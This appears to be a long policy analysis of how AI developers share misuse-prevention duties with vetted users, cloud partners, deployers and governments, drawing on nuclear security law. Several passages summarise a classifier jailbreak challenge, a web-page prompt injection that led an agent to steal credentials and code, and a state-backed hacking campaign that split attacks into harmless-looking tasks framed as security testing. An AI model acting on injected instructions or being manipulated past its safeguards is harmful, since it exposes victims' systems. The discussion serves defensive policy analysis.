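Some legitimate work looks like misuse. A security team may need to write a working attack to test its own defenses, and a classifier that blocks attack code would block this work too. Developers therefore check who some users are and then give them a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

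In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic called this vetting a "compensating control" because it would make up for the safeguard that the company removed. The ASL-3 deployment standard in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required the company to show that its other controls on trusted users would "provide equivalent levels of assurance". Vetting, secure access, monitoring, logging and incident response plans could all count towards this. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

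Equivalence is a demanding standard because getting past the classifiers takes an attacker a lot of time, and somebody who steals an exempt user's access key can skip that work. In a public challenge on an earlier version, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight. Anthropic estimated that those four needed 50 hours on average.

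Anthropic manually vets the users it exempts from its classifiers, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, how well it protects its information and whether it has followed the usage policy. Anthropic also monitors their use, requires them to meet security standards, pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys and can switch the classifiers back on. Based on these measures, it judged that an attacker was unlikely to exploit an exemption. The case for vetting is mostly a description of the process, unlike the published case for the classifiers, which includes test results.

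Judging each customer separately can also understate the risk. Suppose a developer approves 200 organisations and each has a 1% chance a year of losing a working key. The chance that at least one loses a key in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Monitoring after approval therefore matters at least as much as the decision to approve.

During 2026 these exemptions grew from individual arrangements into large programs. In April OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The company had also trained a variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to be more permissive about security work.

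Applicants to OpenAI must identify their organisation and explain how they plan to use the model. OpenAI may also ask about their security capabilities and the defensive work they want to do, and it does not approve requests automatically. Approved users are responsible for keeping their use "within the approved scope". Under the terms attached to the form, applicants' answers and attestations become part of the agreement.

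OpenAI's application questions are similar to the comments column in a railway hazard record, because both have the recipient commit to something in its own words. But a train operator uses the column to explain how it will control a hazard, while OpenAI mostly asks who the applicant is and what it wants to do. A bank could describe its testing programme accurately while saying little about which of its staff will hold the key.

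In *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its application form, OpenAI says that the checks, together with its existing safeguards, greatly reduce the risk of misuse, though it does not expect them to prevent all of it. Applicants must be willing to answer further questions both before and after they get access.

Anthropic opened a similar route in June through Project Glasswing, a programme run with the US government. The company gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies Mythos 5, the same underlying model as its public Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* put the number of partners at roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. Approved biology researchers could also use the model, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security,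 Data Retention*.

Anthropic now offers a newer model through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on models that anyone can buy, such as Opus 5.5. Two customers may therefore use the same product with different safeguards, depending on what Anthropic has learned about them.

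A developer can hold vetted users to their stated purpose only if it can see what they do. Forrester reports that at the June launch Anthropic kept all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, whether or not customers wanted this. According to the security site Botcrawl, OpenAI may restrict its more permissive models for customers whose data it does not retain and for those who use the models through another company's platform. In both cases OpenAI knows less about the user and the purpose of a request.

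Of the four routes, vetted access comes closest to a complete transfer of duty. The recipient is identified, knows and agrees to the terms, and is checked by the developer, though not by anyone independent. But the duty is narrow. A hospital that joins such a scheme is responsible only for its own staff and keys. It does nothing about the well-funded weapons team that a misuse argument excludes, and its exemption is another thing that team could steal.

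### Models in a partner's cloud

Many companies buy AI models from the cloud provider they already use, and the models run in that provider's environment. The ASL-3 standard has a separate criterion for this arrangement. It required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the other criteria in a partner's environment, even if the partner had different safeguards. For trusted users, Anthropic had to demonstrate equivalent assurance before it relaxed safeguards. The level of protection is meant to be the same in both cases, but a document can describe a safeguard that nobody has tested in the partner's environment.

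Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its classifiers were consistent across environments and its access controls were uniform. Its slower monitoring and rapid repairs also covered every environment, with "some technical implementation differences". Readers cannot tell how much those differences matter because Anthropic kept the supporting evidence internal for confidentiality.

Anthropic was more specific about theft. Partners had to match its own security controls, including multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, protection against insiders, audit logs, penetration testing and approval before anyone deploys a model. A large cloud company can do all of this and has its own reasons to. These duties are far better than a general promise to prevent misuse because an assessor could inspect them one by one, though Anthropic's list does not name an assessor.

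When someone misuses a model through a partner's cloud, three companies may each hold part of the evidence. The cloud company knows who pays for the account, the deployer knows which person typed the question, and the developer's classifier may have flagged the answer. If no contract requires one of them to combine this evidence, each can reasonably assume that another is doing it.

Safeguards are also hard to keep consistent between routes. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it continually tested its safeguards for consistency across its products, but the gap in its classifiers on contractors' feedback platforms dates from the same month. Anthropic may not have counted those platforms as products. A cloud partner's environment would count, but the developer has less control over it than over its own contractors' tools.

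### Downloaded weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the same controls it would lose if the weights were stolen, and can only give instructions to the people who use the model. When Meta released its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, it supplied an acceptable use policy, guidance for developers and separate safety filters, and told developers to add safeguards to the systems they built.

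An honest deployer can use the filters in such a package to stop users from getting dangerous help through its app. But a user can also download the weights and run the model at home without the filters, and the guide has no effect there.

A misuse argument that covered published weights would have to address adversaries who can retrain the model. Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic has to show through red-teaming that people with realistic resources cannot consistently get dangerous help from its models. Anthropic acknowledged that such tests may be "difficult or impossible" to pass once a developer releases the weights, because retraining can easily remove safeguards.

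Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried to address part of the problem before release by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model in October 2026 and published the weights in November. Because the safeguard was applied in training, it doesn't depend on deployers or adversaries reading and following a guide.

Moonshot's change also reduced the model's hacking skills less than its description suggests. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reported that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot took on the duty itself instead of passing it to deployers, but the model it gave away was still much better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33%. A skilled enough attacker might also be able to restore some of what Moonshot removed.

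### Shared responsibility schemes for AI

Several organisations have adapted the cloud industry's division of duties to AI. In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published an AI Controls Matrix that divides responsibility for security measures among cloud companies, model developers, application builders and customers. Most of the threats it covers, such as poisoned training data, stolen models and denial of service, are attacks on an AI service or its owner.

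Similarly, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard calls for alignment with work by the Cloud Security Alliance, NIST and CoSAI, an industry coalition on secure AI, but its ASL-3 deployment standard, which covers misuse through an account, refers to none of them.

The cloud model is hard to extend to AI misuse because it assumes that customers want to protect themselves, as buyers of Windows do, whereas an AI customer may be the adversary. A scheme that makes "the customer" responsible for preventing harmful use also gives that duty to customers who are bioterrorists. The scheme can still work when an honest deployer stands between the developer and the adversary, but it must then distinguish the deployer from the deployer's users.

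Government frameworks also give a lot of responsibility to organisations that use AI. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares documents from five jurisdictions. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Each one applies NIST's profile for generative AI according to its own requirements, resources and tolerance for risk. Under Singapore's framework for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), an organisation remains accountable for the agents it deploys. Canada's voluntary code covers companies that manage advanced systems as well as those that develop them.

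A retailer can use its own tolerance for risk to decide how many wrong answers it will accept from a chatbot, but that tolerance is a poor guide to how much help the chatbot should be allowed to give a stranger who wants to attack a water company. NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models, revised in January 2025, addresses this problem more directly, but it is written mainly for developers.

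### Duties under the EU's AI Act

European law makes some of these duties compulsory. The AI Act uses the word "deployer" more narrowly than most of the industry, for an organisation that uses a finished AI system. The company that builds a model into that system is the system's provider, and the developer is the model's provider. In December 2026 the duties of the developer apply, but most of those further down the chain do not:

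| Who | Main duties that bear on misuse | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Give companies that build on the model a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | Also assess and reduce that risk, and protect the model from theft | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage foreseeable misuse, resist manipulation by outsiders, and tell deployers of known risks | Delayed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
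| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep logs | The same delay |

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

A "good understanding" could require detailed disclosure or very little. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a developer might report only strong performance on many tasks and a few general caveats, and that a company building on the model has few ways to demand more. A developer could arguably meet this duty without telling anyone which adversaries its misuse argument excludes. Deployers would then lack that information too, because a system's provider can warn them only about what it has learned from the developer.

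Under an amendment the EU adopted in June 2026, a company that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes the system's provider. The original provider must then help it comply by supplying technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. This is close to what a chipmaker gives a carmaker. However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system to a high-risk use, even if a company does so anyway.

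The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are stricter about a related use of disclaimers. Under them, a provider cannot keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk class merely by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of service. The provider must exclude those uses consistently across all its materials. If the materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable, the system still counts as high-risk.

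The delayed duties will be poorly suited to misuse even once they apply. A system counts as high-risk because of its intended purpose, such as deciding university admissions, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. An ordinary coding agent may be neither, although it would be more useful to a criminal than an admissions tool would. Deployers' duties are also limited. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the main one relating to misuse is to take technical and organisational measures to use the system as instructed. Other rules ban manipulative uses and require disclosure of deepfakes, but deployers do not have to anticipate new ways somebody might misuse or hijack an agent.

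The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models makes far greater demands, which fall on developers. The code is voluntary, but developers that follow it are presumed to comply with the AI Act. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They must also consider how the model behaves inside larger systems with tools, leave a margin for error, and hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable.

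Gardhouse and colleagues think the code's provisions on restricted access and staged release are among its more promising for agents. They add that once a developer has granted access, these provisions give the developer no way to influence how a customer builds the model into an agent. Much of the remaining work is left to monitoring and to downstream companies, which have few legal duties to do it.

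### Reusing a developer's safety case

A deployer that wants to take its part seriously might begin with the developer's safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a role-play that tried this. Over twelve weeks, a team of four acted for RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wanted to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots.

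The risk they studied was misconduct by the model. Google DeepMind had published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. It argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm in this way. The team hoped to use this as a component safety case, as a carmaker uses the documents that come with a chip, and found three obstacles:

- Google DeepMind had made its claim only for use inside Google, where it could assume that oversight of a certain quality existed.
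- The claim concerned severe harm, which the reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of that.
- The case had unresolved objections, some of which its own authors had raised.

The first and most fundamental obstacle was that the case's claim about what the model could not do depended partly on people at Google watching. Barrett and colleagues write that a customer acquires the AI but not "the oversight environment with the controls that makes the claim hold".

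The evidence is limited because the company was fictional, the team tried to reuse only one safety case, and the same researcher led both the trial and the earlier review that found many of the objections. But the first two obstacles depend on Google DeepMind's claims and would face any customer that wanted to rely on them.

How much of this applies to misuse depends on how a deployer or customer gets access to the model. A customer with an ordinary account gets the developer's classifiers along with the model, because both run on the developer's servers. That customer therefore has part of the environment that RobotCorp lacked. A company that downloads the weights is in RobotCorp's position, since it doesn't get the developer's monitoring, bug bounty or account bans. Vetted users and customers of a partner's cloud are somewhere in between.

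The mismatch in thresholds applies more directly to deployers. A payment company wants to know whether criminals could use its assistant to defraud pensioners of $5 million. A developer's argument that its model adds little to the risk of a catastrophe may not settle that question, even if the argument is sound.

Evidence about misuse is also harder to transfer between deployments than evidence about scheming. A model that cannot scheme in one company may well be unable to do so in another, if the conditions are similar. But misuse also depends on adversaries, who are not part of the model. A homework app and a tool for virologists attract different people, so evidence about who attacks one is of little use in predicting who will attack the other.

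Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply each model with application conditions like those that suppliers already provide under the three engineering standards. Developers would also supply an analysis of how the model can fail and how attacks on it might proceed, along with test results that help customers judge how capable an adversary they should plan for. The developer would tie the test results to one version of the model, so that customers would know when to reassess.

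The conditions a developer sets to guard against misuse could be quite ordinary. It might require a deployer to give every user a separate identifier, keep the classifiers on, and respond within one working day to a warning about an account. A deployer can accept or refuse each condition, and an assessor can test it. A deployer that could not respond within a day would have to say so, and the developer could then shorten its own response time or drop the claim that relied on the deployer's response time.

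The second and third items are harder to share, because a list of promising attacks is also useful to attackers. For this reason, Anthropic withheld details of the threats it had prioritised. A developer could share such material in confidence with vetted deployers, much as Snowflake shares its audit report. It could not share it that way with everyone who downloads a model, and some customers with ordinary accounts are the people it is trying to stop.

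### Who should have the final say

Wang argues that the organisation that deploys an AI system should have final authority over what the system does there. A developer knows its model but often does not know a customer's contracts, local regulations and chain of approval, or how much damage a particular action could do. The customer knows these things and will be held responsible for the result. If the developer decides instead, it has what Wang calls "authority without consequence".

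Wang, who works at a company in Toronto, is partly arguing for a method of approving and recording AI actions that Wang had already proposed. The paper's reasoning is still persuasive for the actions it considers, such as changing a production system, moving data or making a purchase. A bank, for example, should decide whether its AI agent may transfer a customer's money. Wang also accepts that developers, or those who regulate them, need strong authority over the release of dangerous capabilities.

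The argument is weaker for misuse, because a company that authorises its own purchases has not authorised a stranger to get help with a weapon through its app. Wang also wants whoever bears the consequences to have the authority, and the victims would bear most of the consequences of a successful attack.

A deployer also sees too little of a user's activity to recognize a weapons project spread across several apps. Anthropic expects that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers to make a weapon. Someone who needed 60 could ask five questions in each of twelve apps, and no deployer would see more than a twelfth of the project. If all twelve apps used the same developer's model, that developer might be able to connect the questions. A deployer that became suspicious could close the user's account, but the user could continue on the other eleven apps.

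Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that deployers can reduce misuse to some degree, but that model developers arguably have "far greater leverage". Developers decide when to release a capability, who gets it and which safeguards come with it. Like Snowflake, they can also protect every customer on their servers at once.

Deployers have an advantage against attackers who hijack someone else's agent. Researchers demonstrated this kind of misuse by hiding instructions in a web page that led Google's Antigravity agent to steal login details and code. The deployer chooses which files and tools its agent can reach, so it can keep passwords away from an agent that reads web pages. It also has a reason to do so, because the passwords are its own.

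Deployers can also know who a user is. If a request about toxins leaves its purpose unclear, the university that employs the researcher can check the grant, the laboratory and the supervisor. This is a good reason to ask deployers to confirm identities and purposes and to report discrepancies, but a much weaker reason for a developer to assume that deployers will catch a determined adversary, particularly one who carefully poses as a legitimate customer.

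## What states have taken on

A government can arrest people, gather intelligence and deploy soldiers, so companies may reasonably look to it to deal with adversaries they can't stop, but it may not have agreed to do so. US nuclear law has separated reactor owners' duties from national defence since 1967, but this leaves much unsettled.

### The enemy-attack rule

Under 10 CFR 50.13, a company that applies to build a US nuclear reactor does not have to include design features or other measures specifically to protect it from open attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person" (FindLaw, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*). The rules for advanced reactors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued in March 2026 contain the same exemption (CustomsMobile, *Attacks and destructive acts*).

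The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), adopted the rule during a dispute over Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami, where Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors in 1966. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, wanted the AEC to consider whether the reactors could survive a bombing attack from Cuba. He was less concerned about an attack in 1967 than about one between 1970 and 2011, when he expected the reactors to be running.

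The board that heard the application let Siegel take part, then asked the AEC whether enemy action was relevant. The AEC told the board to exclude the issue because the agency was already proposing a rule that would do so. When Siegel tried to question witnesses about an attack, the board stopped him.

The AEC gave three reasons for the exclusion. A civilian company could neither accurately predict how an enemy would attack nor design defences against it. The country had always relied on the military for such defence, so that all citizens shared the burden. Much of the relevant information was secret, and discussing the rest in public hearings would be unwise.

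Siegel sued and lost in *Paul Siegel, Petitioner, v. Atomic Energy Commission and United States of America* (1968), usually shortened to Siegel v. AEC. The D.C. Circuit held that Congress had given the AEC enough discretion to exclude enemy attack. An applicant had to prove that its plant was secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever a foreign enemy might be able to do in 1984. As the court understood the AEC's decision, a stricter rule would have stifled civilian nuclear power altogether.

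### Relieving the operator does not oblige the state

The AEC did say that protection against enemy attack was the responsibility of "the nation's defense establishment" and of the agencies in charge of internal security. But an exemption for reactor owners does not place a duty on anyone else. Neither the rule nor the court's decision requires the armed forces to station air defences near Turkey Point, to plan for an attack on it or to tell the owner whether they have done so. The judges only had to decide whether the AEC could license the reactors without hearing evidence about such an attack.

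The armed forces have a general duty to defend the country, so the AEC was relying on a duty that already existed. It argued that a reactor was like other structures vital to the economy, and that the nation as a whole shared the risk. The general duty may be enough protection against bombers, which an air force watches for anyway. It is less reassuring against a few saboteurs in a van, because no specific unit is responsible for expecting them at a given reactor.

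An AI developer that leaves defense against foreign intelligence services to the government is relying on the same kind of general duty. Counter-intelligence agencies try to catch foreign spies, but they may not be watching a particular company's servers. The developer needs to confirm with the agency that it is watching them before relying on it.

### What reactor owners must withstand

Reactor owners still have to defend their plants against other attackers. The design basis threat describes the attackers that a plant's own security force must be ready for. The NRC tightened it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, first by order and then through *Design Basis Threat* (2007), a rule it issued after receiving 919 public comments.

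The 2007 version requires plants to prepare for attackers who are willing to kill and die, who may come in several groups through different entrances, and who may have help from an insider. They may bring a bomb by land or water, or attack the plant's computers. The public rule omits the number of attackers and their exact weapons. Those details are in restricted documents, which the NRC shares with people who have clearance and a need to know.

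The NRC sets the limit at what a private security force can "reasonably be expected" to defend against. Guards can generally carry only weapons that civilians may own, so the NRC thought it unreasonable to require them to defeat an attacker whom only military weapons could stop. Several members of the public suspected that cost had determined the limit. The NRC denied this and agreed that the law does not let it consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate.

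Some commenters wanted nuclear plants to prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replied that one official report had counted four separate, coordinated hijackings, although the FBI had treated the day as a single act by four teams. The worst precedent is therefore an attack by 19 people or by about five, depending on which count a regulator uses. A misuse argument that excludes "well-resourced teams" leaves similar room for judgement about which attackers it excludes.

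The NRC defines the design basis threat by what attackers can do and ignores who they are or who sponsors them. An attack that exceeds it is "beyond-DBT", whether or not the attacker is an enemy of the United States. This is practical, because guards who see four armed people at the fence cannot check who is paying them. The result is two exclusions that overlap:

| Attack | What the reactor owner must do | Whom the government expects to help |
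|---|---|---|
| Within the design basis threat | Be ready to defend the plant with its own security force | Local police, under plans made in advance |
| Beyond the design basis threat | Keep responding, though less effectively | State and federal authorities, with no fixed division of work |
| By an enemy of the United States | Nothing specifically for this purpose | The armed forces and internal security agencies |

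AI developers often define the adversaries they exclude by identity, such as "state programmes", but a classifier cannot tell from a request whether it comes from a state. Defining the exclusion by resources and skill would at least let the developer test whether a safeguard works against adversaries up to the stated level.

### Attacks from the air

The best-known attack beyond the design basis threat is an attack from the air, the kind that prompted the revision. Congress had told the NRC to consider such attacks, and a campaign group had asked it to make owners build steel shields against airliners. The NRC considered both and left air attacks out of the design basis threat. It had maintained that stronger security at airports and airlines was the best protection.

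Campaigners and two states challenged this in court, but a federal appeals court ruled against them (*Public Citizen v. NRC*, Environmental Law Reporter, 2009). The judges said that "adequate protection" did not mean "absolute protection", according to Courthouse News.

The NRC still gave plant owners some responsibility for dealing with airliner strikes. In February 2002 it ordered them to plan how to keep the reactor and the spent fuel cool if an explosion or fire destroyed a large part of the plant. Its inspectors found significant differences between the plants' plans, so it issued more guidance and inspected every plant again in 2005. The NRC also studied the effects of airliner strikes on a few plants and judged that a strike was unlikely both to damage the core and to release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

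These plans work regardless of who caused the fire. An owner can therefore have a duty to limit the damage without having a duty to stop a particular attacker. Developers could make the same distinction. A company that cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service can still agree in advance whom it will call when it discovers a theft and what it will tell them about the stolen model.

### The boundary that the NRC declined to draw

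Several commenters asked the NRC to state where the plant owner's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The NRC refused, saying a set boundary was "neither possible nor desirable". It preferred to encourage everyone to work together so that a plant under attack could draw on every available resource.

It is reasonable that guards should keep fighting even if an attack is slightly larger than the design basis threat. The NRC expects them to do so, and expects the authorities to send whatever is needed. It has also made some concrete arrangements, such as advance plans with local police and rapid reporting of attacks so that federal help can come.

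But the NRC's expectation does not bind the Pentagon. The NRC acknowledged that it could neither put plant security under federal control nor require the military to deploy forces, so it has no authority over the organisation that is supposed to deal with the threats it excludes from owners' duties. It did not want either power, because guards who answered to someone other than the plant's managers might complicate decisions about reactor safety during an attack.

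*Nuclear Plant Security* (2014), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that has long pressed for stricter rules, says it is unclear who is responsible for threats beyond the design basis threat. The NRC would say that everyone is responsible. Sharing responsibility this way makes anyone's preparations hard to check, because no agency has a stated share of the work for an inspector to measure them against.

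### What international guidance asks of the state

The International Atomic Energy Agency advises each state to set a threat level above which the state itself is mainly responsible. The state should then base the design basis threat on adversaries below that level. The plant's owner may still help against stronger adversaries by protecting the plant or limiting the consequences.

The guidance also explains how a government can exclude adversaries. The government starts from a national assessment of who might attack. It can first drop those who lack the ability to cause serious harm, and then those with neither the motive nor the intention to attack. The IAEA urges caution, however, about dropping a highly capable group only because it seems uninterested. The government should document its reasons and reconsider if new information undermines them.

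The agency warns that a government should not exclude an adversary from the design basis threat because existing security would defeat it. The owner might later remove that security, since nothing in the design basis threat would require it. A developer's misuse argument could similarly exclude criminal gangs because identity checks keep them out. If the developer dropped the checks a year later because they inconvenienced customers, the argument would still exclude the gangs, even though the checks no longer kept them out.

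The IAEA's first test is harder to apply to AI. A government can assess a gang's ability to blow up a reactor separately, because that ability doesn't depend on the reactor, but an AI model may supply the ability that a group lacks. Each new model can therefore make a threat of an adversary that the developer had good reason to exclude from the argument for the last one. The IAEA suggests reviewing threats every 12 to 18 months, or sooner after a significant change. A developer that releases several models a year would need to repeat the review for each.

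The larger difference is who decides what to exclude. Under the IAEA's guidance, a public authority sets the threshold after considering comments from the other bodies affected, so it knows what it has excluded. An AI developer that publishes a voluntary misuse argument chooses its own exclusions, and the government may learn about them only when the public does. Telling policymakers about the most worrying pathways, as Anthropic plans to do for novel weapons, would narrow this gap in what the government knows.

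### Evidence of gaps in nuclear security

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests security at nuclear plants with mock attacks, a kind of check that could also be useful to AI developers. Lyman, the Union of Concerned Scientists' director of nuclear power safety, recounts the results in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026). By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of them, or 47%, the mock attackers simulated enough damage to cause a meltdown, even though owners had strengthened their security beforehand. About 5% to 10% of plants now fail each year.

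The improvement suggests that testing works, but the tests cover only attackers whom the owners must be able to repel. A plant can pass without showing whether the armed forces would arrive in time to stop a stronger group. The NRC and the Department of Homeland Security have reviewed how well local and state authorities could respond, which is a partial check on the government's part of the defense.

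Lyman also describes how al-Qaeda overestimated the state's defences. The official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September found that the group had considered a nuclear plant near New York as a target and rejected it partly because it expected the airspace to be protected. Events soon showed that it was not. The mistaken belief may have protected the plant that day, but a government can't rely on attackers repeating that mistake. Lyman adds that the NRC has never required plants to defend themselves against jets or drones.

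Congress's auditors, the GAO, also criticized the NRC. Their *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) credited the NRC with efforts to improve security but concluded that it should improve how it set the design basis threat.

In April 2026 the NRC decided that plants would run their own mock attacks by 2028, with NRC inspectors observing. Lyman objects that owners could arrange the exercises so that their guards win. The NRC (2026) replies that it will keep the authority to review and approve the scenarios, and that plants must meet the same requirements as before. Who chooses the scenario matters because a security force can rehearse for an attack it helped design.

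### Passing an ordinary threat to the police

The government may soon also take over part of the security work that nuclear plant owners now do. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would abolish the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant. Owners could rely partly or entirely on police or other armed responders from outside, though they would need the NRC's approval before relying on them entirely.

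Timing is the main difficulty. If attackers need 12 minutes after the first alarm to reach vital equipment, guards who take four minutes to get into position would be there in time, but police who take 20 minutes would not. Thicker walls could delay the attackers until police arrive, and the NRC would require a site-specific analysis to show that a plant's design and security together met the standard. Some new reactors might pass easily, if they can withstand sabotage without guards or police intervening.

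The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that police have other priorities, which could delay them, and that they lack the training and equipment to fight modern terrorists. Both objections concern the police's ability to act. A police department could sincerely agree to protect a reactor and still have every car at a motorway accident when the alarm sounds. The NRC's approval would assure the owner that the arrangement was lawful, but it would not make the police more able to respond.

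The proposal would also let security forces hold two drills a year instead of four. The NRC believes that mature training programmes make this safe, and estimates that the whole package would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The savings would go to the owners, while the extra work of responding would fall partly on police forces funded by local taxpayers.

### State-backed theft of model weights

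The AI threat most like an enemy attack on a reactor is a foreign state's theft of model weights. RAND published a five-level security scale in 2024. Level four should stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers, such as one with about 100 people and a budget of up to $10 million. Level five is meant for those powers' top-priority operations, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

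In a passage that Anthropic quoted in February 2026, RAND concluded that the fifth level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. This is a stronger claim than the AEC's about Turkey Point, which was that it was impracticable for a reactor owner to defend against a foreign military. RAND found that a developer could not reach the required level with the methods then available, so a government order alone would achieve little.

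An intelligence agency could help an AI company by warning it that a particular group was targeting it, vetting employees who handle the weights, or testing its defences with secret methods. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies offered more general help, issuing guidance on deploying AI systems securely that included advice on protecting weights. Such guidance is useful against ordinary thieves, but companies have to carry it out themselves.

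When Anthropic wrote its first scaling policy in 2023, it expected that one company would find it difficult or impossible to make its models robust against misuse by state-level actors. It hoped that by the time models were capable enough to need such protection, governments would see the danger and coordinate on the safeguards. By February 2026, it judged that government action on AI safety had moved slowly and that discussion of safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the US federal level.

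That is one company's view of governments, and officials might describe their efforts differently, but it shows that Anthropic did not consider the transfer complete. The company also accepted part of the blame for the weakness of the case it could make to governments. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. A government that waits for clear evidence may not get it from the current tests.

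### Screening orders for DNA

States can act against biological weapons when synthetic DNA is sold, a step that no AI developer controls. Someone who has learned from a model how to assemble a virus may still need to buy its genetic material. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

Governments have taken different routes to get them to do this:

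- **United States.** A 2024 White House framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. Its requirements were due to start in late April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days.
- **United Kingdom.** The government published screening guidance in October 2024, which suppliers could follow voluntarily.
- **European Union.** In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty.

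Each measure requires the supplier to look for dangerous orders. A supplier is a better-defined recipient of this duty than "society", and it can screen orders without knowing which AI model the customer used. It can also refuse to sell its product, which gives it more control than a deployer has over a user who can move to another app.

The measures work better against some excluded adversaries than others. Screening does much more against a novice, who probably has to order DNA from a company, than against the well-resourced teams that misuse arguments leave out. A state programme, for example, can make its own DNA or set up a respectable laboratory to place the order. A rule tied to federal funding also does not cover a private buyer who never applied for any. And if a model helps an expert design a new toxin, the toxin's sequence may not resemble anything on the supplier's list.

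If a developer cites screening as a reason to lower its risk estimate, it should therefore say which adversary it assumes and which suppliers it relies on. It would also have to revise the estimate if a government withdrew or delayed a rule.

### A state-backed hacking campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic described how an excluded adversary had gained access to its model by an ordinary route. Hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state backed the hackers. China denied involvement.

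The hackers split the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

Anthropic discovered the campaign in September and investigated for about ten days. It closed the accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and shared what it learned with the authorities. Anthropic could close the accounts without help, but the victims had to secure their own systems, and only a government could try to prosecute the hackers or pressure the state behind them.

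This was better than silence because it gave the people who could act information about a specific attack, though only after the attack had begun. An agency that receives such a report learns about one campaign but is not committed to finding the next.

National cyber agencies help by warning potential victims. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assessed that AI would almost certainly make hacking more effective over the following two years, and that organisations would need to keep pace. Informing organisations of a threat is one part of transferring a duty to them, but it also leaves them with most of the work. A hospital that reads the assessment still has to find the money to replace its old computers, and it remains vulnerable if it can't.

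### Testing a model and accepting what remains

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the public bodies most directly involved with developers' misuse arguments. Their specialists test models for dangerous abilities and try to get round the safeguards. If they find no way round the safeguards, a developer might be tempted to treat the result as the government's consent to any remaining risk.

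In February 2024, the British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said that its evaluations were not comprehensive, that it did not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it was not responsible for the release decisions of the companies whose systems it evaluated. The statement was about releases in general and did not address particular adversaries, but a developer could hardly read it as an offer to take on the adversaries that its own misuse argument excludes.

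In the United States, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint research and feedback on possible safety improvements. The Commerce Department reorganised the body as CAISI in June 2025 and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. Its tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

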